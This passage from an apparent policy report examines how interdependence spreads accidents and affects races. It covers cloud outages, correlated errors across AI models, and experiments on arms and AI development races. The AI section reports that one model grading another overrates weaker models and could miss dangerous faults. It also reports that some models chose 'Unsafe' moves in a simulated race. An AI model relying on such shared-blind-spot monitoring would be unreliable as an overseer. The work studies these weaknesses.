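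Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected that Perrow never gave a clear way to measure complexity or coupling, and that ordinary management failures could explain Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since it allows for decades without an accident. Sagan still found it more persuasive than the optimists' view when he studied accidents in nuclear forces. The theory's most useful lesson for dangerous technologies may be that people shouldn't rely much on a backup until someone has checked whether it shares faults with the original.

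### What the 2011 earthquake did to distant firms

The four prefectures hit hardest by Japan's earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 produced only 4.6 per cent of the country's output. Their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom to see how far the damage spread. They compared firms that had customers or suppliers in the disaster area with firms more remotely connected to it.

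| Relation to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| customers | 3.8 |
| suppliers | 3.1 |
| customers of their customers | 2.8 |
| suppliers of their suppliers | 2.1 |

The disaster therefore harmed firms that had no dealings with the affected area and may not have known that they relied on it. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that it lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points, and that the loss would have been 0.21 points if no supply links had connected firms inside and outside the area. By that estimate, the links account for a little over half of the damage. The 0.21 figure comes from a model, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the links. The comparison also leaves out what firms gained from the links in ordinary years.

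Such losses spread further when customers can't easily find substitutes. Carvalho and colleagues cite Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who studied natural disasters in the United States and found that a damaged supplier's customers lost output. The losses also reached those customers' other suppliers, but only when the damaged firm made a specialised input. A shared supplier is most dangerous when its product is a chokepoint, meaning an input that one supplier or country controls and that users cannot quickly replace.

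### CrowdStrike and the cloud

Firms can fail at the same time without passing the failure to each other. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update required 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20, which crashed the machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

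Microsoft estimated that the update had disabled 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. The damage was large because many of the disabled computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, an insurer that covers computer outages, put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took longer to recover than its main competitors.

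Computers at a hospital and an airline with no connection to each other failed because both organizations had bought the same CrowdStrike product. More business partners wouldn't have protected either organization if those partners had bought it too. A slower release could have limited the damage, even with a single supplier. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to one machine in a hundred and waited an hour, the update might have disabled about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since adopted staged releases.

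The October 2025 failure of Amazon Web Services (AWS) involved both a shared supplier and a cascade. AWS rents out computing power, and many of its services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. InfoQ (2025) traced the outage to a hidden fault in the automated system that maintains the database's internet addresses. AWS ran three copies of part of this system as a precaution. One copy fell behind and applied an old set of addresses just as another was deleting old sets, which left the database with no address. Perrow might have predicted a fault like this, since it arose from an interaction between backups.

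According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database disruption lasted less than three hours and the whole incident about fourteen and a half. Errors in a service that distributes internet traffic began almost three hours after the database recovered. Curry reported in *Massive AWS Outage Affects Snapchat and Canva* (2025) that Britain's tax portal went offline, and that Snapchat and Duolingo were down for hours because they had no backup provider. AWS, Microsoft and Google together held over 60 per cent of the cloud market.

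Microsoft's outage of November 12 and 13, 2026, shows why spare capacity matters. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) attributed it to a hidden software defect, a surge of traffic as the Teams messaging service switched to backup systems, and equipment that was offline at the time. This resembles the ten-firm example because the load from a failed part falls on parts with too little spare capacity. The outage reached 74 countries, and British police forces couldn't receive crime reports online. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cited an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses.

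A tracker cited by Financial Express recorded 18 major outages at four internet infrastructure companies from January to November 10, 2026, compared with 44 in the previous six years. Growth in the number of cloud services may explain part of the increase.

These outages don't prove that customers would be better off on their own. Suppose 1,000 firms would each lose ten hours a year on their own servers, at different times, or five hours in a shared cloud, all at the same time. The cloud halves total downtime, but for those five hours no firm can turn to another for help, which is a serious drawback if the firms are hospitals.

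### When AI models make the same mistakes

Organisations that use the same AI model share its errors even when it is working normally. Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a scoring method can look like the best choice for each user but leave society worse off when everyone adopts it, because they all make the same errors.

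Buying models from different companies may not protect much against shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a harder set of questions, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As laboratories compete to build more accurate models, their products may therefore become worse backups for each other.

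Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen AI model to rank applicants for the same kind of job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent.

A similar problem affects safety checks. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade another, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. A laboratory that uses one AI model to inspect another could miss dangerous faults for the same reason.

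Models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which could distort these figures. The models in both studies are older than the best ones available now.

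Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation in the multiple-choice data disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own results, so a blind spot that all the models share can look like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, and it returned as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues say they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

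The reason two models fail on the same tasks may not matter to someone who needs a backup. Suppose each model fails on 10 tasks in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on about one task. If both fail on the same ten because those tasks are hard, the second model adds no protection. The reason does matter when choosing a remedy, because a model with different training might correct a shared blind spot but would not help with a question that no current model can answer.

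### Spreading accidents and speeding races

Evidence that dependence spreads accidents does not show that it speeds up races. Damage from an earthquake or a faulty update spreads between linked parties whether or not they are rivals, but a race requires at least one side to fear coming second. The banks and power stations in the network models have no rivals. The outage records measure lost sales and cancelled flights, but not whether any government sped up a dangerous programme as a result.

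A shared failure could leave a race unchanged. If two AI laboratories rent computers from the same cloud company and it is down for a day, both lose a day. If they use different companies, an outage at one company delays only the laboratory that uses it, and the other laboratory gains a day on its rival.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the supply of chips and minerals, notes that "a single failure or a single decision" at a sole supplier can affect everyone downstream. An accidental failure and a deliberate cut-off may do the same immediate damage, but only the cut-off reveals something about a rival's intentions. It can be hard to tell them apart at first. IT-Online's *Microsoft outage exposes risks of concentrated digital workflows* (2026) reported that the lack of a confirmed cause during the outage fed speculation about a cyberattack. A government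 that mistook an accidental failure for a rival's deliberate act might respond by racing.

Accidents could also change how leaders value their ties. In the earlier example based on Copeland's theory, a state that would gain 40 by racing and lose trade worth 50 starts to race once its leaders think the trade has more than a 20 per cent chance of ending anyway. A 2 per cent chance of a lasting accidental break wouldn't change their decision. But if they learned from an accident how much damage a rival could do on purpose, they might raise their estimate of that chance by much more than 2 percentage points.

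The usual protection against accidents can weaken the restraint that dependence provides. Suppose the same state builds stockpiles and finds a second supplier, which together would replace 60 per cent of what it would lose in a break. An earthquake abroad would now do it much less harm. But its loss from a break has also fallen from 50 to 20, which is less than the 40 it would gain by racing, so racing becomes worthwhile. The state may have been preparing only for earthquakes, but its rival can't easily tell these precautions from preparations for a break.

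## Experiments on races, arming and trade

The models of trade and of races predict what people would do if they worked out their best move. Experimenters can test these predictions by paying people to play similar games under different rules. For example, they can run a small arms race with trade and again without it, which is impossible with a real conflict such as the Cold War.

### An arms race with and without trade

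*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports the experiment that bears most directly on whether trade restrains rivals. In it, 228 students at an Australian university played in fixed pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one rocket for AU$1. In any round, either player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike the other. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier winnings, kept only a tenth of later ones and could never strike again. If the striker had fewer, the striker suffered these penalties instead, and if the two had the same number, both did.

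Nobody could make money by striking, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never arm or strike. Fear was the main reason to do either. In two versions of the game, 82 per cent of players who bought rockets said when asked afterwards that they had wanted protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said that they had wanted to strike. Any lead in the game was also decisive, because one extra rocket was enough to ruin the other player.

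In the basic game, both players started without rockets and could see how many the other had. Another version hid the rival's stock. A third gave one player a head start of half a rocket, so they could never have the same number. The last version kept the head start and added trade, which a strike would permanently end. In each round of trade, the players had 60 seconds to agree how to divide AU$7, and if they failed, they received only their lottery winnings.

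| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic game | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| hidden stocks | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| head start | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| head start and trade | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

Trade cut the share of pairs with a strike from 70 to 27 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that reduction is wide, from about 19 to 67 percentage points, because there were so few pairs, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Trade reduced strikes even though the gains from it were not very large. Most pairs split the money equally, which gave each player AU$3.50, at most AU$1.80 more than the lottery would have paid.

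Spending on rockets was slightly higher with trade, though the difference was well within the range of chance. Strikes could have hidden a reduction, because they usually end the need for rockets and so lower spending in the version without trade. But even among pairs that stayed at peace throughout, players who traded spent AU$3.63 on rockets, compared with AU$3.17 for those who didn't. Abbink and colleagues conclude that trade was very effective at reducing both arms races and conflict, but their results support only the reduction in conflict. If real rivals behaved like these students, trade would make them less likely to use their weapons but no less likely to build them, so it would offer little protection against a technology that can cause mass harm by accident.

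The experimenters tested trade only among players who started unequal. They added it after seeing that the head-start version had produced the most strikes, and unusually high figures tend to fall when an experiment is repeated, so strikes might have fallen even without trade. Trade also put the players in contact, because they spent up to a minute of each round watching each other's offers. A version with the same contact but no money to divide would show how much of the drop in strikes came from the gains from trade and how much from the players getting used to each other.

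### Balance and secrecy

In the basic game, players who stayed equally armed kept the peace, but they spent heavily to do it. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket at every opportunity, so neither ever had a lead and neither struck. Each spent AU$12 on weapons they never used. In the other 17 pairs, one player took the lead at some point. Thirteen of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as one player was a rocket ahead.

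Strikes were more common when one player had a head start, although the difference from the basic game was only just statistically significant. A large gap seemed safer than a small one. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs with a head start kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the gap was half a rocket. But nine of those 15 came in the first round, when no other gap was possible, so the pattern may reflect how quickly frightened players attack more than which gap is safest.

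Hiding each player's rocket stock from the other nearly eliminated strikes. A gap opened in 16 of these pairs, and none of those 16 fought. Players still spent as much on rockets as in the basic game. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the game was safer when players didn't know their rivals' strength. This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Koh's case for visibility, because the students in this experiment had no way to agree on a slower pace.

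### Making conflict more destructive

Nobody gained from a fight in the rocket game, but Smith, Houser and colleagues, in *The Costs of Conflict*, gave 108 American students a financial reason to start one. Pairs competed for a resource worth 100 in each round. Each player first bought up to five units of arms and then chose peace or conflict, and either could start a conflict alone. If both chose peace, they divided the resource in proportion to their arms, but they had to pay for those arms again in every round. If they fought, a computer picked the winner, with better odds for the better-armed player. The winner took whatever was left of the resource in that round and all later ones. Neither player paid for arms again, just as victory removes the need to arm in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's two-period model.

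In one version, a conflict always destroyed 10 of the resource. In another, each unit of arms on either side destroyed 10. Students chose conflict 72 per cent of the time in the first version but 37.5 per cent in the second.

The payoffs explain much of the difference. If both players bought three units and the match lasted four rounds, which was the average, each would get 80 from peace in either version. Conflict would have an expected value of 150 if it destroyed 10 of the resource, but only 50 if it destroyed 60. The experiment therefore shows that people fight less when fighting destroys more, but not that linking the damage to arms matters in itself, because the link also made the total damage much larger. Even in the more destructive version, students chose conflict more than a third of the time, although peace paid better on average.

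In the more destructive version, raising the price of a unit of arms from 10 to 30 led students to buy about two units instead of three, but the share of choices for conflict rose from 37.5 to 55 per cent. Staying armed and at peace now cost more, and a fight between less-armed players did less damage. Part of the increase in conflict may come from a rule that rounded losses up to zero, which protected students who had spent heavily and then gambled on a fight. In the version with fixed destruction, the price made no clear difference.

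Cheap weapons can still be dangerous. Arms in this game do harm only if somebody chooses to fight, but a pathogen can escape from a laboratory in peacetime. If cheaper tools led more laboratories to make pathogens, accidents could become more likely even if attacks became rarer.

### Growing and shrinking economies

Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, used a game between an established power and a rising one to test an idea close to Copeland's. In each period, players could leave things as they were or challenge their rival. The experimenters told them to expect a growing, constant or declining economy. Conflict was most common when the economy was declining and least common when it was growing. Growth also made the established power less likely to issue a challenge early on, and the rising power then became more restrained too.

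The result fits Copeland's claim that pessimism encourages conflict, but expecting to grow isn't the same as expecting to trade with a rival. A country that expects rapid growth from its own inventions might lose little by ending trade with its rival, so its optimism would give it no particular reason to protect the relationship.

### Telling people about trade

Angell thought that interdependence would restrain countries only if people believed that conquest no longer paid. Tanaka, Tago and Gleditsch (2016), in *Seeing the Lexus for the Olive Trees?*, tested part of this idea with 1,751 adults in Japan in March 2015. Respondents read that their government had decided to station destroyers at a group of islands that Japan controls and China claims. Some also read about trade between the two countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, average approval was 3.84 among those who read nothing about trade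 and 0.16 lower among those who did, so the average respondent still leaned towards approval.

The content of the trade message had little effect on approval, which averaged 3.68 among people who read that trade was high and 3.66 among those who read that it was low. Approval also did not differ significantly by whether trade was growing or constant, whether the countries exchanged semiconductors and aluminium or cardboard and paper bags, or which country depended more on the other. The survey was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference as big as the main effect, but not a much smaller one.

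If respondents had weighed what Japan would lose in a conflict, heavy trade should have deterred them more than light trade. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people follow a simpler rule of thumb, in which any trade is enough to deter them. That is plausible, but it means the survey gives little support to the idea that voters become more cautious as dependence grows.

Japan and China were a difficult pair to test. Over 70 per cent of respondents to another question said they would rather pay $1,500 for a laptop from a Japanese trader than $1,000 for the same laptop from a Chinese one. Trade information might have more effect between countries whose citizens like each other better, but those countries are also less likely to race. Voters also can't disapprove of a weapons programme or training run they don't know about.

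### A race with a private risk

None of these games involves a technology that could go wrong by itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 172 pairs of people recruited online. Each player ran a company developing a technology and chose in every round whether to do so safely or unsafely. A Safe move took the company one step forward, while an Unsafe move took it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the players never knew which round would be the last.

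The company that had gone further won a prize of 100, or each got half in a tie. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. For example, if half of a winner's moves had been Unsafe and the maximum was 60 per cent, it had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Companies that lost the race ran no such risk.

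The rules imply these average payoffs for a ten-round race:

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both are always Safe | Each player, if both are always Unsafe | A player who makes one Unsafe move against a rival who makes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 63 | 110 |
| 60% | 60 | 28 | 105 |
| 90% | 60 | 7 | 101 |

The game represents a harmful race when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, but not when it is 10 per cent, because two players then do slightly better by both racing as fast as they can than by both being careful. At every level of risk, however, a player can beat a careful rival with a single Unsafe move and face only a small chance of a setback.

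Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and people with a taste for gambling to choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. Players behaved almost the same at the two risk levels, possibly because edging ahead of a careful rival was about equally tempting at both. They did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent version, which was added later.

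The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In a different statistical model that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may therefore have raced more than others throughout, without each move provoking the next.

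The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two similar analyses. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more risk-taking. None of these patterns was among the registered predictions, so they are best treated as ideas to test in another experiment.

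A setback in the game harmed only the winner, not the rival or any bystanders, so the game doesn't test a shared hazard like the ones in Polborn's and Tan's models. People might take fewer risks if they knew they could ruin somebody else, or more if they thought the other player would ruin them anyway. This experiment can't show which reaction is stronger.

### AI models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han later joined a group that had AI models play the game against copies of themselves. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, also extended it to races with three, four and five players. They tested two small OpenAI models at those sizes:

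| Model | Unsafe moves with three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. This is only weak evidence that the number of competitors doesn't matter, because the payoffs changed with it. By the paper's formula, a round in which everyone chose Safe gave each company a payoff of 0.33 with three players, 0 with four, and -0.20 with five. Larger groups also needed longer prompts. Pham and colleagues had no matching two-player races for comparison and ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. They don't claim to have isolated the effect of adding a competitor.

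Differences between models were much larger. In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent, while humans averaged 56 per cent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on nearly every move at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This happens to match the payoffs for two players who always make the same choice, as a model playing a copy of itself may well do. People varied far more from one another than copies of most models did.

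Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time. But it worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. They didn't give the other models this test, so it is hard to know whether those models' moves reflected the incentives or just the wording of the prompt. Wording had a large effect in the models they tested for it. Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from very cautious to very bold raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

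### From players to governments and laboratories

Experiments are a good way to test whether an incentive can change behaviour. In the rocket game, players with the same head start struck much less often when they could trade, and the result isn't confounded by the differences in history and culture that complicate comparisons between real countries. This is useful evidence that the prospect of future gains can restrain frightened people. But we can't infer from an hour-long game played for about AU$30 how much trade would restrain a government.

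Decisions in governments and laboratories also involve many people. A student in the game can strike by pressing a button, but a political leader has to persuade ministers and officers, and a company's investors and staff may disagree about the risk. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might come closer to the peaceful outcome that theory predicts. That is possible, but the game treats every strike as a decision, so it leaves out the organisational accidents that worried Sagan.

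Most players in these experiments were anonymous strangers, whereas real rivals know each other's identity. Gries, in *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, had students from the United States, China and Japan play a game in which they could attack each other first. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. The peace that trade brought to pairs of students at one university might therefore be harder to achieve between countries that already distrust each other.

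The rocket game's most serious omission is any test of the critics' claim that dependence provokes rivals to break free of it. Players couldn't stockpile goods, find another trading partner or spend money on becoming self-sufficient. Nor could one player threaten to cut off trade while keeping another source of income. Apart from the head start, the two were equally dependent. The experiment therefore tested whether trade restrains conflict when most of the reasons to fear dependence are absent, and it still found no reduction in arming.

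### An experiment on dependence and numbers together

None of these experiments varies both how much rivals depend on each other and how many rivals there are. Studying the two separately isn't enough, because one may change the effect of the other. Suppose a player gains 12 a round from trade. If there is only one other player, someone who makes an Unsafe move could lose all 12. If the trade is spread evenly among four others and only one cuts ties, the loss is 3. Each of the four may also hope that another will punish the player, since cutting ties hurts the punisher too. Extra rivals could therefore weaken the restraint that trade provides, even if they had no other effect on racing.

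A suitable experiment could have people race in groups of two or five, with or without trade that others can withdraw. The payoff from a round in which everyone is cautious should be the same for both group sizes, and a disaster should harm every player. Researchers could compare a disaster whose risk depends only on the most reckless player, as in Polborn's model, with one whose risk rises with every player's shortcuts. Another version could let players buy a substitute for what they get from trade, to test whether dependence makes them more cautious or leads them to prepare for losing that trade.

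Suppose trade lowers the share of groups that suffer a disaster by 20 percentage points more in pairs than in groups of five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, such an experiment would need roughly 200 groups in each of the four basic conditions, or about 2,800 people. That is about twelve times as many as played the rocket game, but online recruitment should make it possible.

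## Statistical studies of trade and war

Economists and political scientists compare thousands of pairs of countries, year by year, to see whether pairs that trade more fight less. Many have found that they do. Showing that trade is the reason is much harder, because researchers can't assign trade to countries at random, as an experimenter can with players in a game. Very few researchers have looked at arming.

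Each observation in these studies is one pair of countries in one year, such as France and Spain in 1975. Researchers record how much the two traded, whether they had a military dispute, and other things that might matter, such as distance and alliances. They then compare otherwise similar pairs to estimate how the chance of a dispute varies with trade.

*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) uses 536,381 observations of pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. It counts a dispute if one country displayed force against the other (by mobilising troops, for example), used force (as in a blockade), or fought a war with at least 1,000 military deaths. Only 2,390 observations, or 0.45 per cent, met that definition, and 453 of those were wars.

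### Why peaceful pairs trade more

Countries at peace with each other would trade more even if trade did little to bring about peace, as Waltz suspected. Martin and colleagues estimate that trade between two countries falls more than 35 per cent below its normal level during a dispute and takes about 17 years to recover. Governments that trust each other are also more likely to open their markets and less likely to fight.

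Ignoring distance can also mislead researchers in the other direction, because neighbours trade more and have more to fight about. Suppose that pairs of neighbouring countries have a 6 per cent chance of a dispute each year if they trade lightly and 4 per cent if they trade heavily, while distant pairs have a 0.3 per cent chance if they trade lightly and 0.2 per cent if they trade heavily. Heavy traders then have a third less risk in both groups. But if 80 per cent of heavy-trading pairs are neighbours and only 20 per cent of light-trading pairs are, the overall rates are 3.2 per cent for heavy traders and 1.4 per cent for light ones. A researcher who ignored distance would conclude that trade more than doubled the risk.

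Distance is at least easy to measure. Trust between governments isn't, so adding more control variables can't fully solve the problem.

### Cheaper flights as a natural experiment

One way around this is to find something that changes trade but doesn't otherwise affect conflict. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, used improvements in air transport between 1962 and 2014. Aircraft can fly fairly directly while ships have to go around continents, so better aircraft helped trade between some pairs of countries far more than between others.

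CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from a Washington think tank, gives two examples of how aviation affected trade. Goods going from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 kilometres by sea but less than 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aviation made little difference to their trade. In both cases, the difference between the sea and air routes has nothing to do with how well the governments get on.

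Suppose cheaper flights raised trade by 20 per cent for pairs with roundabout sea routes but left it unchanged for the others, and disputes fell by 9 per cent more among the pairs that gained. If flights affected conflict only through trade, the extra trade must have caused the extra fall in disputes. At that rate, doubling trade would cut disputes by about 30 per cent, which is roughly what the study found, according to CSIS. Christopher Meissner co-wrote both the study and the CSIS article, so the article isn't an independent assessment.

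A 30 per cent cut is a large change in a risk that is usually small. At the average rate in Martin and colleagues' data, it would reduce disputes from 4.5 to about 3.2 per 1,000 pair-years. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, it would reduce the annual risk from around 5 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

Feng and colleagues report that the result remains after accounting for many possible confounders, and that trade also made conflicts less intense. As a further check, they studied the 1985 opening of Soviet airspace, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Trade between the affected countries rose sharply, and the estimated effect on conflict was similar.

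The main weakness of the method is that flights carry people as well as goods. Söderlund (2019), in *The Importance of Business Travel for Trade*, studied the same opening of Soviet airspace and found that trade grew even in goods that rarely travel by air. It grew more in products that rely on advanced technology, probably because selling them takes more meetings. Some of the reduction in conflict might therefore come from personal contact rather than from the fear of losing trade. The same doubt applies to the rocket game, since its trading partners also spent time bargaining with each other.

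The Soviet check can't remove this doubt, because it also relies on flights. Another problem is that Moscow's decision was political and came shortly before the Cold War eased. Countries as far apart as Western Europe and East Asia also seldom fight each other anyway.

Aviation may also affect conflict by making countries richer. *Trade and Income* (Feyrer 2009) had already used the difference between air and sea routes to study how trade affects income. Longer-range aircraft can also carry troops and bombs, which would tend to hide a peaceful effect of trade.

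CSIS concludes that broad efforts to reduce trade with rivals will, on average, make conflict more likely. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The estimate comes from trade that grew because transport improved, whereas a government that deliberately cuts trade also reveals something about its intentions. Trade in general may also affect conflict differently than trade in a few strategic goods does.

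### Barbieri and the years before 1939

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Low to moderate trade dependence went with fewer disputes, but extensive dependence went with more. She found no effect on wars. Her data covered 14,341 pair-years with 270 disputes and 14 wars, and she controlled for shared borders, alliances, relative strength and whether both countries were democracies.

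With only 14 wars, however, even a large effect would be hard to detect. Suppose half of the pair-years had heavy trade and heavy trade halved the risk of war. We would then expect about nine wars in the pair-years with light trade and five in those with heavy trade. If trade had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 40 per cent of the time.

The finding that heavy traders had more disputes is harder to dismiss, because fighting disrupts trade and so should make heavy traders look more peaceful than they are. It fits Waltz's argument that close ties give countries more to quarrel about.

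The period studied may explain some of the difference from Feng and colleagues' result. Trade and military disputes were both common in the late nineteenth century, as Martin and colleagues show, and both collapsed between the world wars. Barbieri's controls would not remove a trend shared by the whole world, so some of the link between trade and disputes could be due to worldwide changes rather than trade itself. Martin and colleagues also criticise her for leaving out distance. Her control for shared borders only partly accounts for it, since countries can be close without sharing a border.

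Researchers also measure dependence in different ways, such as trade with a partner as a share of total trade or of national income. Suppose a country with an income of 1,000 has total trade of 20, including 10 with a neighbour. Trade with the neighbour is 50 per cent of its total trade but only 1 per cent of its income. Another country with the same income has total trade of 600, including 60 with its neighbour, which is 10 per cent of its trade but 6 per cent of its income. The choice of measure determines which country counts as more dependent, so ties that count as "extensive" in one study may count as modest in another.

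Asymmetric dependence can't fully explain Barbieri's result, because she found that extreme dependence went with more disputes even when it was symmetrical. She did find that peace was most likely between countries that depended on each other. Martin and colleagues' study doesn't help test the explanation, because they average the two countries' dependence. A pair in which each country's imports from the other equal 5 per cent of its income looks the same as one with figures of 9 and 1 per cent. The finding about doubling trade likewise doesn't show which side needed the trade more.

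### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues make a different distinction, between a country's trade with its rival and its trade with everyone else. In their model, two governments bargain over a dispute, and neither knows how well the other expects to do in a war. Each is tempted to exaggerate its prospects to win concessions, and sometimes they bluff their way into a war that both would have preferred to avoid. The more a war would cost them, the less likely this is. As a share of a country's welfare, the average cost is

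*σλ*/(*σ* − 1) + *tm* − (*λ*/(*σ* − 1) − *u*)*M*

Here *λ* is the share of each country's productive capacity that the war destroys. Imports from the rival make up a share *m* of income, and war raises their price by *t*. Imports from all other countries make up a share *M*, and war raises their price by *u*. As in the model of arming and import prices, *σ* measures how readily buyers switch between goods.

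Suppose *σ* is 8, which is typical of published estimates, and war destroys 7 per cent of capacity, raises the cost of trade with the rival by 6 per cent and leaves other trade unaffected. If a country spends 10 per cent of its income on imports from the rival and 30 per cent on imports from others, war costs it 8.0 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 8.3 per cent. Doubling imports from the rival raises this to 8.9 per cent, while doubling imports from others lowers it to 8.0 per cent. Imports from others reduce the loss because war leaves both countries producing fewer kinds of goods, and a country that buys more from elsewhere is less affected by this.

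Trade with other countries has the opposite effect if war disrupts it enough, which in this example means raising its cost by more than 1 per cent. Martin and colleagues found that countries in a dispute export about as much to others as before and import at most about 5 per cent less. With *σ* at 8, a 5 per cent fall corresponds to a cost increase of about 0.7 per cent, so the increase could come close to the 1 per cent threshold.

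To estimate the effects on actual disputes, they used trade from four years earlier and allowed for the previous 20 years of disputes, votes at the United Nations and many other factors. They then calculated how likely disputes would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the results were:

| Trade between the two countries | Trade with everyone else | Chance of a dispute in 2000 |
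|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

By this estimate, three decades of growing trade raised the risk between nearby countries by about a fifth.

The study's evidence that trade between two countries keeps them at peace is weaker than its evidence on their trade with others. In the main analysis, the effect of trade between the two countries was significant only at the 10 per cent level. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time, the effect of trade with others remained but the effect of trade between the two disappeared, which they attribute to poor trade records for countries in conflict.

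Both effects appeared clearly when the study used two outside influences on trade, European tariff concessions to poor countries and economic growth in third countries. But this analysis had to leave out the countries that granted such concessions, including the United States, Japan and members of the European Union. The study's best evidence on causation therefore omits many of the countries most able to build dangerous technologies.

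Lee and Pyun (2016) disagree about trade with third countries. In *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, they studied 243,225 pair-years from the same half-century and found that openness to global trade made conflict less likely. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they suggest that customers elsewhere prefer peaceful partners and that a conflict can damage trade with those customers too. This amounts to a higher *u* in the formula above.

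*Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe* uses changes in winds and tropical cyclones to isolate the effect of trade with the New World between the mid-seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries. Growth in that trade lowered the chance that a conflict would begin between European countries from 2.3 to about 1.9 per cent, partly because the countries feared losing it. Whether trade with third parties restrains rivals or frees them to fight may depend on whether war would interrupt it.

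### Buying from more countries

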